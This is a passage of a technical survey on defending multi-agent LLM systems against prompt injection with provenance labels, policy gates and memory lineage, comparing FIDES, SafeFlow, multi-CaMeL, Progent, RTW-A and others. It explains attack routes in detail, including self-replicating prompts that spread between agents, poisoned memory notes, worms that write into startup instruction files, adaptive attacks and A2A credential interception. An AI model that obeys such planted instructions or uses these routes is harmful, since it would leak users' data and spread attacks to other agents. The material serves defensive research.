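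| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

AgentDojo's automatic scorer counted 29 of the runs as successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed all 29 and found that none had broken the policy.

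This is better evidence for enforcement than a count of failed attacks on an ordinary agent, because the model's own caution can't explain the result. The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%, which is a large loss. The attacker's instructions were also fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the policy might look for harm that an agent can do with the actions it still has.

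### SafeFlow holds risky actions until the end

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), designed for teams of agents, checks how the agents' steps fit together. An assignment to read the contact list and an assignment to send an email may each look harmless on its own, so SafeFlow delays the email until it has checked the path that led to it.

Its seven labels describe kinds of risk instead of naming origins:

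- Two labels mark protected sources, one for sensitive data and one for credentials such as passwords.
- Four labels mark risky actions, which are sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands, and overwriting or deleting data.
- One label marks input that could take control of the system, for example by changing what the planner does.

In the supplier example, SafeFlow would work as follows:

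1. A language model reads the user's request and assigns the first labels.
2. A model divides the work into subtasks. Ordinary code then builds a graph of the tasks, messages, tool calls and agents, and copies labels along its connections.
3. For each point in the graph, a model gathers the relevant evidence from earlier messages and tool results.
4. Reversible actions run at once. Mailer's email has to wait.
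5. Ordinary code examines the whole graph. It finds a path from the contact list, which has a sensitive-data label, to an outside address, and discards the email.

Three of these steps rely on a model. The final rule is deterministic, as in FIDES, but it can only act on the records it receives. If the model in step 1 or step 3 fails to identify the contact list as sensitive, the rule may not block anything. The label for sending data outside is more reliable because SafeFlow assigns it by tool type.

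Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on four benchmarks, then repeated the tests with four jailbreaks, which reword a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 69.3% | 12.7% |
| MultiLingual jailbreak | 74.1% | 19.1% |
| GPTFuzz jailbreak | 76.4% | 20.9% |
| ReNeLLM jailbreak | 80.5% | 25.5% |
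| JailBroken jailbreak | 85.5% | 32.3% |

SafeFlow did better than three other defenses in every row of the results table. The best of those three allowed 27.5% of the original attacks. SafeFlow also completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% for the undefended system.

The rise from 12.7% to as much as 32.3% may have happened because rewording makes it harder for a model to recognize the risk and assign the right label. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that the jailbreaks weaken the evidence available at individual steps. They also tried three attacks on SafeFlow's records, such as disguising the target of an action, which succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time. In another test, they planted text meant to mislead SafeFlow's own model, but the most effective version, a false claim of authorization, raised attack success only to 15.4%.

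Much of the benefit comes from carrying labels between agents. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with FIDES's zero, because only one of the four benchmarks focuses on prompt injection. The others cover dangerous requests, risky code and harmful web browsing. An integrity label doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because the request comes from a trusted source. SafeFlow addresses a wider problem than FIDES and gives a weaker guarantee.

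### Stopping harm and stopping spread

Suppose the instruction on page B is a self-replicating prompt that also tells Mailer to send out the contact list. Two policies would treat it very differently.

The first policy guards only the tools. Reader copies the attacker's text into its report, which is labeled U. Planner reads the report and copies the text into its assignment to Mailer, also labeled U. Mailer then asks to email the contact list to an outside address, and the policy blocks the request because it is labeled U. The list isn't sent, but all three agents now have the attacker's text in their prompts. They can pass it to any other agent they write to, and that agent might have a tool that someone forgot to guard.

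The prompt could even go out by email. The relaxed FIDES rule lets Mailer send an untrusted body to a trusted recipient, so the price comparison can go out even with the prompt inside it. The colleague's own assistant might then obey the prompt. SafeFlow blocks an outside email only when the path to it breaks a rule, and it doesn't hold back messages between agents. FIDES doesn't check replies to the user by default, although Costa and colleagues explain how to add such a check. *SPA* (2026) describes a later design that checks labels on both tool calls and what the agent displays.

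The second policy also applies to messages, and it allows text into another agent's instructions only if the text is labeled T. Reader's report is labeled U, so Planner's model never reads it, and the prompt does not spread beyond Reader.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show why agents need such a rule even when each is secure by itself. They connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their original programs, as CaMeL guarantees. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its written instructions to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as the user's request. The notification agent's program therefore included the attacker's email address.

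They then proved that every hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if any tool returns untrusted data and agents can use tool results in their requests to one another. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but can't see the data, which stays in variables. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

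Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates differ by about nine attacks out of 4,745. All of those attacks had passed from one agent to another as text, which the message rule prevents, but the rule's logic is a stronger argument for it than these numbers are.

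The message rule also blocks useful reports. Suppose Reader discovers that supplier B has discontinued the product and recommends another. Under the second policy, Planner's model can't read the recommendation, and its program will continue unless it has a step for this case. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw similar failures. Some tasks needed a step that the program didn't have. In others, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for different ones, which the parent agent used without noticing.

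| | Only tools guarded | Tools and messages guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Does the planted text reach Planner's and Mailer's models? | Yes | No |
| Can Mailer send the contact list outside? | No | No |
| Can the comparison go to the colleague? | If the rule allows an untrusted body or the user approves | If the rule allows an untrusted body or the user approves |
| Can Reader report an unexpected problem in its own words? | Yes | No |

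As a compromise, the system can let Reader send Planner a few facts in a fixed format. A price of up to $100,000, in cents, has about 10 million possible values, so it carries about 23 bits. Three prices carry about 70 bits, or roughly nine characters of text. That is too short for a self-replicating prompt, but Reader could still send a false price. The format could also include a few standard warnings, such as "out of stock", but someone has to think of them beforehand.

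Even the second policy leaves the attacker's text in the system as data. The quarantined models still read it and may copy it into their output. If that output goes into an email, an assistant at another company could read it as ordinary text.

A message rule also has to cover enough of the network. In the earlier example, each infected agent infected two others on average. A rule on tools leaves that number unchanged. If a message rule covers a randomly chosen share g of the connections, the number becomes

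2(1 − g).

Outbreaks die out when this number is below one, which requires g to be more than one half. Multi-CaMeL covers every connection in a hierarchy where each agent has a single parent. It doesn't yet cover agents that write freely to one another, the arrangement in which a self-replicating prompt could spread fastest.

No study appears to have measured how enforcing labels affects the spread of planted text between agents. The tests of FIDES, ELBA, SafeFlow and multi-CaMeL count how many attacks reached their goal, but not how many agents the planted text infected. SafeFlow's full title mentions blocking "malicious propagation", but its main measure is also attack success.

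*Mind Viruses* (2026) follows a self-propagating text through a chain of agents and estimates the chance of infection at each step. A language model examines each agent's files and counts the agent as infected only if the files contain the text's main content and would probably lead the agent to pass it on. Running such a chain with no rules, with a rule on tools and with a rule on messages would show how much each rule slows the spread.

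In principle, multi-CaMeL should reduce the chance at each step to zero, because the planted text never reaches a model that can give instructions. This assumes the interpreter tracks every dependency, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss some, for example when an untrusted value determines whether the program changes a variable.

### Progent, which has rules but no labels

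A rule that Mailer may write only to company addresses would also have protected the contact list, and it requires no record of where anything came from. Progent applies this kind of rule by checking the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of permitted calls. A language model writes the list for the user's task and can extend it as tool results arrive.

Without labels, Progent can't distinguish an email the user wanted from one prompted by page B if both go to a permitted address. It also has no rule against passing the planted text to another agent unless someone writes one about message content.

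Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows about Progent can get around it. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 8 user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo and repeated the study three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that extends the list, presenting the harmful action as a routine, already approved step.

| Attack success | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
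|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the figure is low partly because the attack was weak. The office tasks don't show whether the defense works, because the model ignored the attacks even without a defense. The averages for the other two parts are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

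With Progent's protection, the share of tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent security tools that use the same general approach, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But they acknowledge that one hand-written attack on one weak model doesn't establish that Progent is robust. They did not try a search like the one Nasr and colleagues used against origin markers, or an attack that uses only permitted actions.

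Their criticism of the whole field matters more than the figures. Most systems that enforce rules outside the model have been tested on attacks that predate the defense. ELBA's forced injections and SafeFlow's attacks on its own records go further, but neither is a sustained search by an attacker who can watch the defense respond.

### Frameworks that ship with enforcement

Some enforcement of labels has reached products that developers can use. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an undated post by a team that includes several of FIDES's designers, describes three examples:

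- Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a security module in its main Python package. The module hides untrusted results in variables and checks labels before each tool call. If a call breaks a policy, it either blocks the call or asks a person.
- GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that keeps one label for the agent's whole context. It enforces built-in rules for selected GitHub tools but doesn't yet support other MCP servers.
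- GitHub's MCP server can add labels to its results. It labels content from public repositories public and untrusted, and content from private repositories private and trusted. The server only supplies these labels, and the agent's scaffold has to enforce them.

Developers have to turn on all three. Maloyan and Namiot found that neither OpenClaw nor Hermes enforced provenance by default in April 2026. Hermes is the scaffold from which Han copied the strong label.

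Defaults and simple labels can weaken these products. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. GitHub's labels could also cause untrusted text to be treated as trusted if a private repository contained text copied from a customer's email. Copilot CLI's single label also makes it prone to label creep, which *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies in simulated agent systems.

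Microsoft also publishes a sample policy for an agent that posts messages to a Teams channel. The policy allows a post if the agent's context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user. This is a sensible rule against leaks, but if everyone on the channel were allowed to read a message containing page B's self-replicating prompt, the policy would let the agent post it, and any other agent that read the channel would receive the prompt.

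## Labels on memory, files and scheduled jobs

Agents save text and read it in later sessions. If the scaffold saves the text without its label, a later session has no record of where it came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that FIDES has this gap because it erases its labels when a run ends.

Suppose Reader opens supplier B's page on Monday and saves a note that lists B's prices and says B needs the company's contact list before it can confirm a quote. On Thursday, the user asks Planner to get the quote confirmed. Planner starts a new session, finds the note and acts on it, though nobody opens the page that day.

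| Step | Label lasts for one session | Label stored with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: Reader saves the note | Text saved, label {user, B} lost | Text and label {user, B} saved |
| Thursday: the user asks Planner to confirm the quote | {user} | {user} |
| Planner reads the note | {user} | {user, B} |
| Planner writes to Mailer | {user} | {user, B} |
| Mailer asks to send the contact list | {user, contacts}: allowed | {user, B, contacts}: refused, or the user decides |

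In the middle column, the policy check runs correctly but uses a wrong label. A confidentiality label on the contact list could still stop the email if that label excludes supplier B. But if the page had planted a false bank account number instead, a confidentiality label would not stop the payment, because paying a supplier reveals no secret.

A scaffold without stored labels could treat everything in memory as untrusted. That would be safe, but the scaffold would also treat Planner's notes about what the user wants as untrusted.

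### How long a planted instruction lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in one tool result and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Each task began a new session, so the instruction could return only through memory. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with five different memory systems.

Four of the systems saved some form of the instruction in 98% or 99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, uses a model to extract facts from each session, and it did so in 61%. Depending on the system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15–46% of runs. After an optimizer revised the instruction using feedback from practice runs, the range rose to 30–71%.

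The instruction also multiplied, because an agent that recalls it and acts on it may save a record of doing so, which becomes a second copy. With the revised instruction and a memory system called A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction received at least one copy saved after the original session. Deleting Reader's original note would therefore often leave the instruction in place. A stored label has to pass to every note the agent writes after reading the first one.

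Waiting for the instruction to fade is unreliable. In longer runs that mixed several kinds of work, its effect weakened over time in four systems. In the fifth, Letta, the agent still followed it in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Letta was also the only system in which the attack always failed if memory already held about 50 harmless sessions.

Screening the text does not solve the problem either. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested a defense that monitors incoming content and anything the agent saves. The defense only reduced the average attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%.

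### Storing the label outside the note

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a monitor that records a note's origin when the agent saves it. The monitor determines the origin from the channel the text arrived through, never from claims in the text. Rewording the note or passing it through a trusted tool doesn't improve its label. The agent can act on an untrusted note only if two independent trusted sources support the action or the user approves that action.

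Louck tested the monitor on eight models, alongside a simplified defense whose labels last for one session. The monitor stopped all of the attacks, while the simplified defense let through 84% of those that stored the instruction directly and 68% of those that disguised its origin, for example by having the agent summarize the text first.

The simplified defense did exactly as badly as no defense because Louck built it to treat everything in memory as clean. This result shows the effect of that assumption and doesn't test FIDES or CaMeL themselves. The monitor still stopped every attack with up to eight sessions between saving and use, while an undefended agent fell for 51% to 61% of them. It also worked with Mem0, which rewrites notes as it stores them. In 96 runs with Mem0, the undefended agent failed half the time and the protected agent never failed. The labels survived the rewriting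 because the monitor keeps them in its own record.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) ranked memories by how trustworthy their sources were. An attack that passed false information through a trusted tool always succeeded when the information took on the tool's rank, and always failed when it kept its original rank. The same ranking made the agent reject a true correction from a low-ranked source. These were small synthetic cases, but they illustrate both the need for a persistent label and a drawback of using one.

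Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage stores each note with its label, a list of the earlier notes it draws on and a cryptographic signature over the whole record. NeuroTaint also keeps its records between sessions but doesn't sign them, so someone able to write to its store could change a label. In a live test of MemLineage, an agent summarized an outside document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. GPT-5.3 Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage.

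MemLineage can also drop labels that seem unimportant, which is riskier. In that mode, a model scores how much each earlier note influenced the new one, and the label passes on only if the score is above a threshold. Ouyang and Hou simulated scores that decline with each rewriting k:

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

With a threshold of 0.3, the label remains after three rewritings but is gone by the fifth, when the score is about 0.22. The final note then counts as trusted, whereas the plain join would have kept the label.

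### AgentWorm and files that load at every start

A saved note affects an agent only when the agent retrieves it, but some files load automatically. OpenClaw marks outside text but doesn't enforce the marks. At the start of each session, it puts a file of operating instructions, which the agent can edit, into the system prompt.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, built a self-replicating attack on it:

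1. An infected agent posts a message in a channel it shares with other agents.
2. A second agent reads the message and adds the attacker's text to its own instructions file.
3. At the next start, OpenClaw loads the file. The model takes the text for its owner's rules and carries out the attacker's task.
4. The agent passes the attack on during ordinary conversation in shared channels.

The experiment tested the attack in 2,250 trials on isolated machines, using five models and three delivery routes: a web page, a third-party add-on and text in the chat itself. A trial counted as a success only if the attack got into the file, ran after a restart and reached the agent's next outgoing message. The success rate was 63% overall, ranging from 40% on Kimi K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks delivered through add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials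 on Hermes.

In all of another 90 trials, the attacker's text was still in the file after five restarts. The researchers also followed chains of up to five handoffs, which averaged 4.8 handoffs through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through chat. The chat chains were shorter because the models weakened the text when they rewrote it.

To illustrate the possible effect at scale, they modeled 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, at least 95% would end up infected. Cleaning half per cycle would still leave 37% to 58% infected. Infection would probably spread more slowly through real channels, since people might notice the messages and not every agent has five receptive contacts.

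The researchers then tested defenses on four of the models. Written rules in the agent's own files reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 55%. The strictest version, which told the agent not to change its configuration at others' request, reduced it to 37%. The next table shows two controls that software enforces.

| | No defense | Limits on shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack saved in the file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
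| Attacker's task ran after restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passed the attack on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

The zero in the last row for shell limits is misleading. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker's task didn't run, but agents still became infected and spread the attack. The sandbox stopped the spread because it discards file changes when the session ends. Presumably it would also discard changes the owner wanted. None of the 14 active deployments or 36 backup configurations the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on.

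They did not test labels. A stored label on the instructions file would make every new session untrusted from its first token, so a policy could block the attacker's task. But sessions would stay untrusted until someone repaired the file, so a single message from a stranger could disable the agent indefinitely. For files that load automatically, it makes more sense to block the write.

### A gate that checks where an action came from

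Maloyan and Namiot designed a gate that lets an agent save an ordinary memory note and records the note's sources, but checks any change to the agent's startup files before it happens.

Each source tag consists of a channel, a person and a device. A message from the owner might have the tag (direct message, owner, owner's phone). The owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust, and these choices apply on every channel. Trusting a whole channel would be too broad, because a group chat can include strangers.

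Anything the agent derives from tagged data gets the union of that data's tags, as with sets of origins. The gate extends this rule to memory, add-ons, files and scheduled jobs. The rule also covers the text of the model's own tool calls, so Planner can't remove supplier B's tag by rephrasing the note in its request to Mailer.

The gate applies to a closed list of consequential actions. The list includes sending messages, other network traffic, running shell commands, writing files outside a scratch area, changing scheduled jobs, and installing or changing add-ons. It also includes reading contacts, with a default limit of 10 reads in 24 hours. If an action would change something and isn't on the list, the gate refuses it. A listed action α goes ahead only if

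Π_α ⊆ 𝒯, or the owner has approved α,

where Π_α is the set of tags on everything that contributed to the action and 𝒯 is the set of trusted tags.

The approval covers one exact action. The scaffold computes a digital fingerprint from the type of action, its inputs, its arguments, its target and the device it will run on. The owner approves that fingerprint on a separate device. If the agent changes an email's recipient, the fingerprint changes and the approval no longer applies. Each approval also expires and works only once, so an attacker can't reuse it to send the same email again.

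On Thursday, the gate would detect supplier B's tag on Planner's note and hold Mailer's email. The owner could then see that the company's contacts were about to go to an outside address. The email would still go out if the owner approved it without looking closely, and Maloyan and Namiot expect some such errors when requests are long.

They prove that every action the gate allows either has only trusted sources or has a valid owner approval. The proof makes seven assumptions:

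- Every read or write of tracked data passes through one of ten checkpoints.
- Tags come from the authenticated source, and the model can't edit them.
- The scaffold can list everything that contributed to an action, and refuses the action if it can't.
- Approvals arrive only through a channel that the model can't write to.
- Nobody can forge an approval.
- A permanent record prevents anyone from using an approval twice.
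- Two different actions never have the same fingerprint in practice.

The first assumption is hard to meet, because an add-on that writes to the disk without using the scaffold's functions would bypass every checkpoint. Maloyan and Namiot therefore also require a sandbox around the agent.

When the design was published in May 2026, attack success had not been measured. The software passes 42 tests, but 13 only confirm that the parts of OpenClaw's code cited in the design exist. Three others run the gate on scheduled jobs with stand-ins for OpenClaw's functions, using five of the ten checkpoints. In one, the gate refuses a job that contains an attacker's address, and in another, it allows a job that comes only from the owner. The planned study would run each combination of attack and defense at least 200 times, with 50 harmless turns between planting the instruction and triggering it. It would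 also use 50 harmless tasks to measure the defenses' drawbacks.

### Keeping untrusted text from coming back as trusted

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, start from a sequence in which an agent writes untrusted text to a file, a later session reads the file, and the agent then does something risky. On three unnamed agent scaffolds, their attack spread through three agents with no human action after the first message, and also crossed from one scaffold to another.

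Their defense, RTW-A, breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of storage.

**Ordinary files.** If an agent has read untrusted text, any file it writes afterwards gets a lasting mark. The scaffold refuses to load a marked file into the model's prompt while the agent can still take high-risk actions:

marked(f) ∧ load(f) ∧ high-risk permissions ⇒ refuse

Ordinary software may still process the file and return a limited result, such as an error code.

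While the agent runs, only a trusted update from outside, such as one signed by an administrator, can change the configuration files that define its identity and rules. This would stop AgentWorm at its second step.

New long-term memories go into a holding area that doesn't load automatically. Software moves an entry into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source, and has a scope, authority and lifetime within set limits. The model can suggest an entry but can't approve it. A record of supplier B's price could pass if the policy accepts its source, but the format would have no field for the request for the contact list.

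When an agent reads outside text for the first time, there is no earlier write to detect, so the agent works with reduced permissions afterward. It can still summarize or analyze the text, but high-risk actions need approval or are blocked. The restriction lasts until the scaffold clears the agent's context or an outside check approves the data.

In the Thursday case, Planner could read Monday's note only after giving up its high-risk permissions. It could then tell the user the note's contents, but it couldn't pass the request to Mailer, because messages to other agents count as high-risk under the rule. The rule therefore limits spread as well as harm.

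Zha and Wang prove that no attack can complete the sequence of writing, reading and acting if the scaffold controls every relevant read and action, keeps marks across sessions, starts from files known to be clean and never lets the model remove a mark. The proof also assumes that high-risk actions are forbidden after an untrusted read, so it doesn't cover actions that a person approves.

They tested RTW-A on one of the three scaffolds, where it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. They don't report how many attempts that involved, and they didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defense. They give even less evidence about how the defense affects the agents' performance and speed. They state that the agents continued to handle requests, update memory and send messages, but they give no task completion rates and withheld their measurements of delay.

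Under the written rules, Reader would lose permission to send its report to Planner once it read a web page. Someone would then have to approve each report or set up a fixed format for it. An agent that answers messages in a shared channel would have the same problem almost all the time.

Ouyang and Hou ran the closest test, using a simple stand-in for this kind of rule that blocked every sensitive action once untrusted text was in the agent's context. Under the stand-in, the agent completed none of 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted information, such as paying a genuine bill with a stranger's note nearby. It completed 9 of them under a finer rule, which checked the source of each detail, such as the recipient or the amount, and replaced an attacker's value when a trusted record supplied the right one. Both rules blocked all the attackers' values. The stand-in lacks RTW-A's typed memory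 and other exceptions, so RTW-A might allow some of the tasks to be completed.

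## Keeping labels intact between agents and organizations

Suppose the user's company runs Reader and Planner but pays another firm to run Mailer. Planner's scaffold records the label {user, A, B, C} for Planner's assignment to Mailer. Mailer's scaffold receives only what is in the message, so the label has to travel with the assignment, perhaps through a broker that forwards jobs between firms. The table shows what can happen to the label on the way.

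| Label is | What Mailer's scaffold receives | What would stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | The assignment without a label | A rule that treats unlabeled messages as untrusted |
| Altered | The assignment with {user} in place of {user, A, B, C} | A signature over the text and label together |
| Forged | A new message with a label that the broker made up | A signature that the broker can't produce |
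| Swapped | A genuine {user} label from other data, offered as grounds for the email | A separate record of what led to the request |

A label can disappear without any attack, because a program that doesn't know about labels will probably leave them out when it builds a new message from an old one.

### Who assigns the first label

A label can also be wrong before it is sent. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that sees only what an agent reads and does. The policy must specify the initial labels in advance, and incoming data takes the label of its source. The monitor then applies the conservative rule, so an error in the list of sources affects every later label.

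Narisetty and colleagues found this first step underspecified in every system they surveyed. They expect deployments to fail when someone has to decide which header, span of text or upstream agent to trust.

GitHub has written down its answers. Its MCP server labels results by type of data, and the code's documentation on pkg.go.dev gives a reason for each choice. Some of the rules are:

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
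|---|---|---|
| Files in a public repository | Untrusted, because outsiders can propose changes | Public |
| Files in a private repository | Trusted, because only collaborators can change them | Private |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | Untrusted, even in a private repository | Same as the repository |
| Logs of automated jobs | Untrusted, because they repeat text from outside | Same as the repository |
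| Releases | Trusted | Public only if the repository is public and no release is a draft |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | Private |

These rules are more careful than Microsoft's summary of them, which describes issues in private repositories as trusted. They are still coarse, since a search that returns twenty issues gets one label for the whole result. According to the documentation, once the items are in the agent's context, the agent can copy them anywhere together. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes filtering by the author's relationship to the project. One setting admits only content from people with an explicit relationship to the project.

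The default for missing labels matters as much as the rules. A developer might add a new page-fetching tool and forget to label its results. If missing labels count as trusted, as in RTBAS and the deployed form of FIDES, supplier B's page is labeled T. Planner's prompt then contains only data labeled T, and everything derived from it is also labeled T, since T ⊔ T = T. Every later check passes with no sign of the mistake. If missing labels count as untrusted, the same mistake blocks some legitimate emails, and the resulting complaints reveal it.

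A client can also work out a cautious label for a tool that supplies none. Microsoft suggests assuming that everything in the request may flow into the result. The client then labels results untrusted if the tool reaches the outside world, and private if it requires a login. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that accepts tools without annotations, but at least one of its formal guarantees covers only labels that someone has established.

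These methods all assume that the tools can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues state this assumption and note that FIDES, RTBAS and CaMeL share it. The assumption is reasonable for tools that a company runs itself, but much less so for a tool server run by a stranger.

### What an MCP message can carry

In the current revision of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, a tool result contains content blocks and an error flag. The example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a weather report for New York, has no field for who wrote the report or who may read it.

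A label could go in `_meta`, a field the Model Context Protocol schema provides for clients and servers to attach extra metadata. The schema reserves only certain key names. An accepted proposal for the protocol already uses the field for trace identifiers, which let developers follow one request through several programs. The previous revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also allowed a `_meta` field on a file embedded in a result, so each file could have had its own label.

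Microsoft and GitHub put their labels in `_meta`, under the key `com.github.ifc/labels`. A label can apply to a whole message or to one part of it. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks to post in a Teams channel. The request as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, while the text to be posted is labeled trusted and readable by two listed people.

MCP also has tool annotations, which are hints about a tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data or can reach the outside world. They describe the tool and not the data, so Reader's fetch tool would have the same annotations whether it fetched an honest supplier's page or a hostile one.

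The receiver doesn't have to honor labels or annotations. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, an ordinary client won't read a `_meta` key it doesn't recognize. Under the specification, clients are to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. A tool with no annotations counts as potentially destructive and open to the outside world, which is a safe default, but the post says that clients vary in how strictly they apply it. It also says that a proposal whose value depends on an annotation being true needs a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

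MCP can therefore carry a label today, but the label has an effect only if the software at both ends supports it.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The server could store a label under that handle. But the model chooses the arguments, so a misled model could supply a handle that belongs to different data.

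### How A2A loses track of who started a task

Agents that communicate over A2A don't show one another their tools or reasoning. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that version 1.0.0 of the protocol permits even when every party follows every rule and turns on every optional safeguard. With the help of language models, they turned the specification into 929 formal statements, then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, and searched the map for missing protections. The search and an automated check left 15 distinct candidates, and three of the researchers confirmed 11 of them by hand.

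One confirmed weakness is the loss of identity over several hops. A2A messages don't contain the user's identity. Each connection authenticates only the two agents at its ends. With a dishonest broker between Planner and Mailer, the attack would work like this:

1. The user logs in to Planner and gives it a job.
2. Planner passes the job to the broker under its own credentials. The broker knows that Planner sent it, but the message doesn't identify the user.
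3. The broker passes the job to Mailer, which needs access to an account and replies that it requires authorization.
4. The reply travels back to the user and appears to come from Planner. It doesn't show which agent wants access or how many agents are in between.
5. The user obtains the credentials and sends them down the chain. The broker keeps a copy for later use.

Every login in this chain is genuine. Mailer can confirm that the broker sent the job but not that the user started it. If Mailer's scaffold labels messages by their authenticated sender, the job gets the label {broker}, which omits the user and the three suppliers.

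Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the originator and every agent in the chain, along with credentials that only the intended recipient can use. In a formal model of the protocol, the attack worked against A2A's existing protections and failed once they added the token. They suggest putting the token in a new core field or a standardized extension, which could also carry a data label. The label would still be needed, because the token lists the agents that handled a job but not the web pages that influenced its wording.

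Another confirmed weakness is that the A2A protocol doesn't record who owns a conversation. A client can continue an earlier conversation by giving its identifier, so another client that knows the identifier can add a task to it. The agent's answer may then reveal the first client's business, and the added text can influence that client's later tasks. A scaffold that assigned one label to the whole conversation would attribute the intruder's text to the first client, so each message needs its own label.

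These findings are about the specification, and the researchers did not try the attacks on deployed agents. They consider the two attacks described here the most severe and are working with A2A's maintainers on fixes for them.

Claims of approval are just as hard to check. Mahapatra had a remote agent claim over A2A that someone had already approved a change, and compared this with a message saying that approval was pending. No model requested the change in any of the 319 usable trials, but none did after the honest messages either, so the test can't show that models resist the false claim. The claim did affect Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in 95% of trials when approval was pending. When the remote agent claimed to have approval, it stopped in only 25% and often ran a read-only diagnostic instead.

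### Signing a label when a tool decodes hidden text

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) designed labels that stay intact even when an agent in the chain is dishonest. In their example, an attacker hides an instruction in the company logo of an email signature, which people and email filters treat as just a picture. A tool later extracts the text, and one agent passes it to another as an ordinary result.

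The defense is a layer of trusted software through which every tool call and every message between agents must pass. They call it decode-time provenance binding, because the layer attaches the label at the moment a tool decodes the hidden text. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result. The layer labels it untrusted if the tool is on a list of decoders, which includes programs that read text in images, or if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted.
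2. The layer signs a record of the result, the tool, the label and the inputs. The signing key never leaves the layer.
3. The layer saves the record in its own ledger and notes that untrusted data has entered this agent's context. The agent gets an identifier for the record but can't edit it.
4. If the agent writes to another agent, the layer adds the same note to the recipient's context.
5. Before a critical call, such as sending an email, the layer looks up the identifiers in the request and traces their inputs back through the ledger. It blocks the call if it finds a bad signature, a missing record or an untrusted source. It also blocks the call if untrusted data has entered the agent's context, even if the request doesn't mention that data.

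Any other result counts as trusted. Taken literally, this default would label the plain text of supplier B's page trusted, because fetching a page decodes nothing. A company using the defense would have to add its web tools to the list or also use ordinary source labels. In the researchers' tests, the attack succeeded when they left a decoder off the list, and the layer blocked a legitimate call when they added a harmless tool that didn't belong there.

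### Why a signature doesn't prevent swapping

Suppose the hidden instruction has misled Planner into trying to export the company's secrets. Earlier, Planner read a harmless configuration file, and the layer gave that file a signed, trusted label. Planner now requests the export and presents the file's record as the data on which the request is based.

The signature is valid, and the label is correct because the configuration file is trusted. But the file isn't why Planner made the request. A signature can prove that nobody has changed a record, but it can't prove that the agent has presented all the relevant records. The missing record is in the ledger, which shows that decoded text entered Planner's context. Planner can't remove that record from the ledger.

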